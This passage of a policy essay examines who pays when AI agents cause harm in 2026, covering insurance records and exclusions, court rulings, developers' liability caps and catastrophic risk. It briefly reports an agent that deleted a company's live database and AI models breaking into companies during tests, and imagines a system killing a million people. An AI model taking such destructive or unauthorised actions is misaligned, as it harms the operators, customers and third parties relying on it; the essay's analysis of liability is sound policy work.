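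Agents should be easier to monitor than drivers in one respect, because their software can record every action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how insurers could estimate losses from such records. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests lower premiums for systems with particular safeguards and surcharges for those that let agents drift unconstrained. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money. One failure in the worked example would use up the $10 million Harbor has just raised.

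Records also have limits. They may show that a person approved a command but not whether they read it. Last year's records may describe a model the operator has since replaced, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes frontier AI as too fast-moving and general-purpose for conventional actuarial methods. Checks borrowed from cyber insurance may not help much either. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, so she has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of existing checks.

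### Who pays in late 2026

The law on harm by AI agents is still unsettled. In June, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) called the question of who must answer to consumers "wide open". In August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer as to who is liable to the companies that AI models had broken into during tests.

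In the United States, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) concerned access to a website, not damages. Amazon had used an anti-hacking law to get Perplexity's AI assistant banned from shopping on its site for customers. The court lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes its reasoning that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) explains that the result depended on the product's design, since the user's own browser contacted Amazon, and that the judges denied creating a new legal regime for agents. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

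If judges applied similar reasoning to damage, more responsibility would fall on users. Users choose the task, but many could pay far less in damages than the developer, which would worsen the judgment-proof problem.

Other decisions have held companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling in June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, and a case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, despite arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise a company could escape liability for mistakes by replacing its employees with machines. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused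 to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Brinsa describes an agent that in April 2026 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software. Customers in that position may recover little from a developer. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use capped what it would owe a user at the larger of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 for a ruined $50,000 database. Business users also had to reimburse OpenAI for claims that outsiders brought over their use of the service. Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar cap, based on six months' fees. Developers often revise such terms, and large customers can negotiate their own.

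Third parties never agreed to these contracts, so they can still sue the developer. But if a business user has promised to reimburse the developer, the user ends up paying, provided it has the money.

Many operators may be counting on insurance they no longer have. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most agent risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention nor price it. Silent coverage is close to the flat premium in the table because an operator can add agents without paying more. Insurers have begun to exclude AI risk. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force and no replacement coverage from insurers in the state-regulated "admitted" market. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading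 through general liability and professional policies, and that most clients haven't checked their coverage.

An insurance exclusion puts the operator's own money at risk again, which should make a wealthy operator more careful. It can't do so if the operator doesn't know about it, and a poor operator may be unable to pay its victims. *Acting with AI* notes that Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, by contrast, are introducing liability cover specifically for AI.

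Business leaders seem to worry about losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites surveys in which about 60% had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and more than 90% wanted insurance for frontier AI risk. Insurance might therefore speed up deployment, which would be good only if premiums reflected the risk.

### Harm that nobody could compensate

In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, and the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion. Even a developer with $1 trillion could pay for only about a tenth of the harm, the same share as in the original example, where the agent's operator became reckless. The developer would pay nothing more for a second million deaths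 once the first million had bankrupted it, and nobody could sue if the system killed everyone.

Any financial incentive has to take effect before a disaster on that scale. Trout suggests that governments could charge developers premiums for risks that private insurers won't cover. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fair premium would be $1 billion, which the developer would pay whether or not the disaster happened. The premium would act as a tax on risk, but setting it would require the same uncertain estimate as Weil's punitive damages.

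Weil and his critics disagree about how far AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem. He has a good case for ordinary accidents, because developers and insurers often know more about the risks than a regulator does. For disasters too costly for anyone to compensate, his case depends on smaller accidents happening first and on damages that American courts would now be unlikely to award.

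Direct limits on deployment are therefore most needed where the possible harm exceeds what the operator and its insurer could pay, or where victims are unlikely to trace the cause. Shavell observes that safety rules can restrain even an operator with no assets, but how well they do so depends on how well the regulator can design them. An operator that obeys the rules also pays nothing for any harm it still causes, so it may still deploy too often. A cap on expected harm, like the one for rocket launches, deals with this only if someone can estimate the chance of failure.

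Limiting what an agent can access requires less guesswork. If regulators let the operator with $2 million connect its agent only to systems where the agent could do at most $2 million of damage, the operator could pay for any failure in full. The agent might earn less than $3 million with less access, but the operator would have to weigh all the harm the agent could cause.
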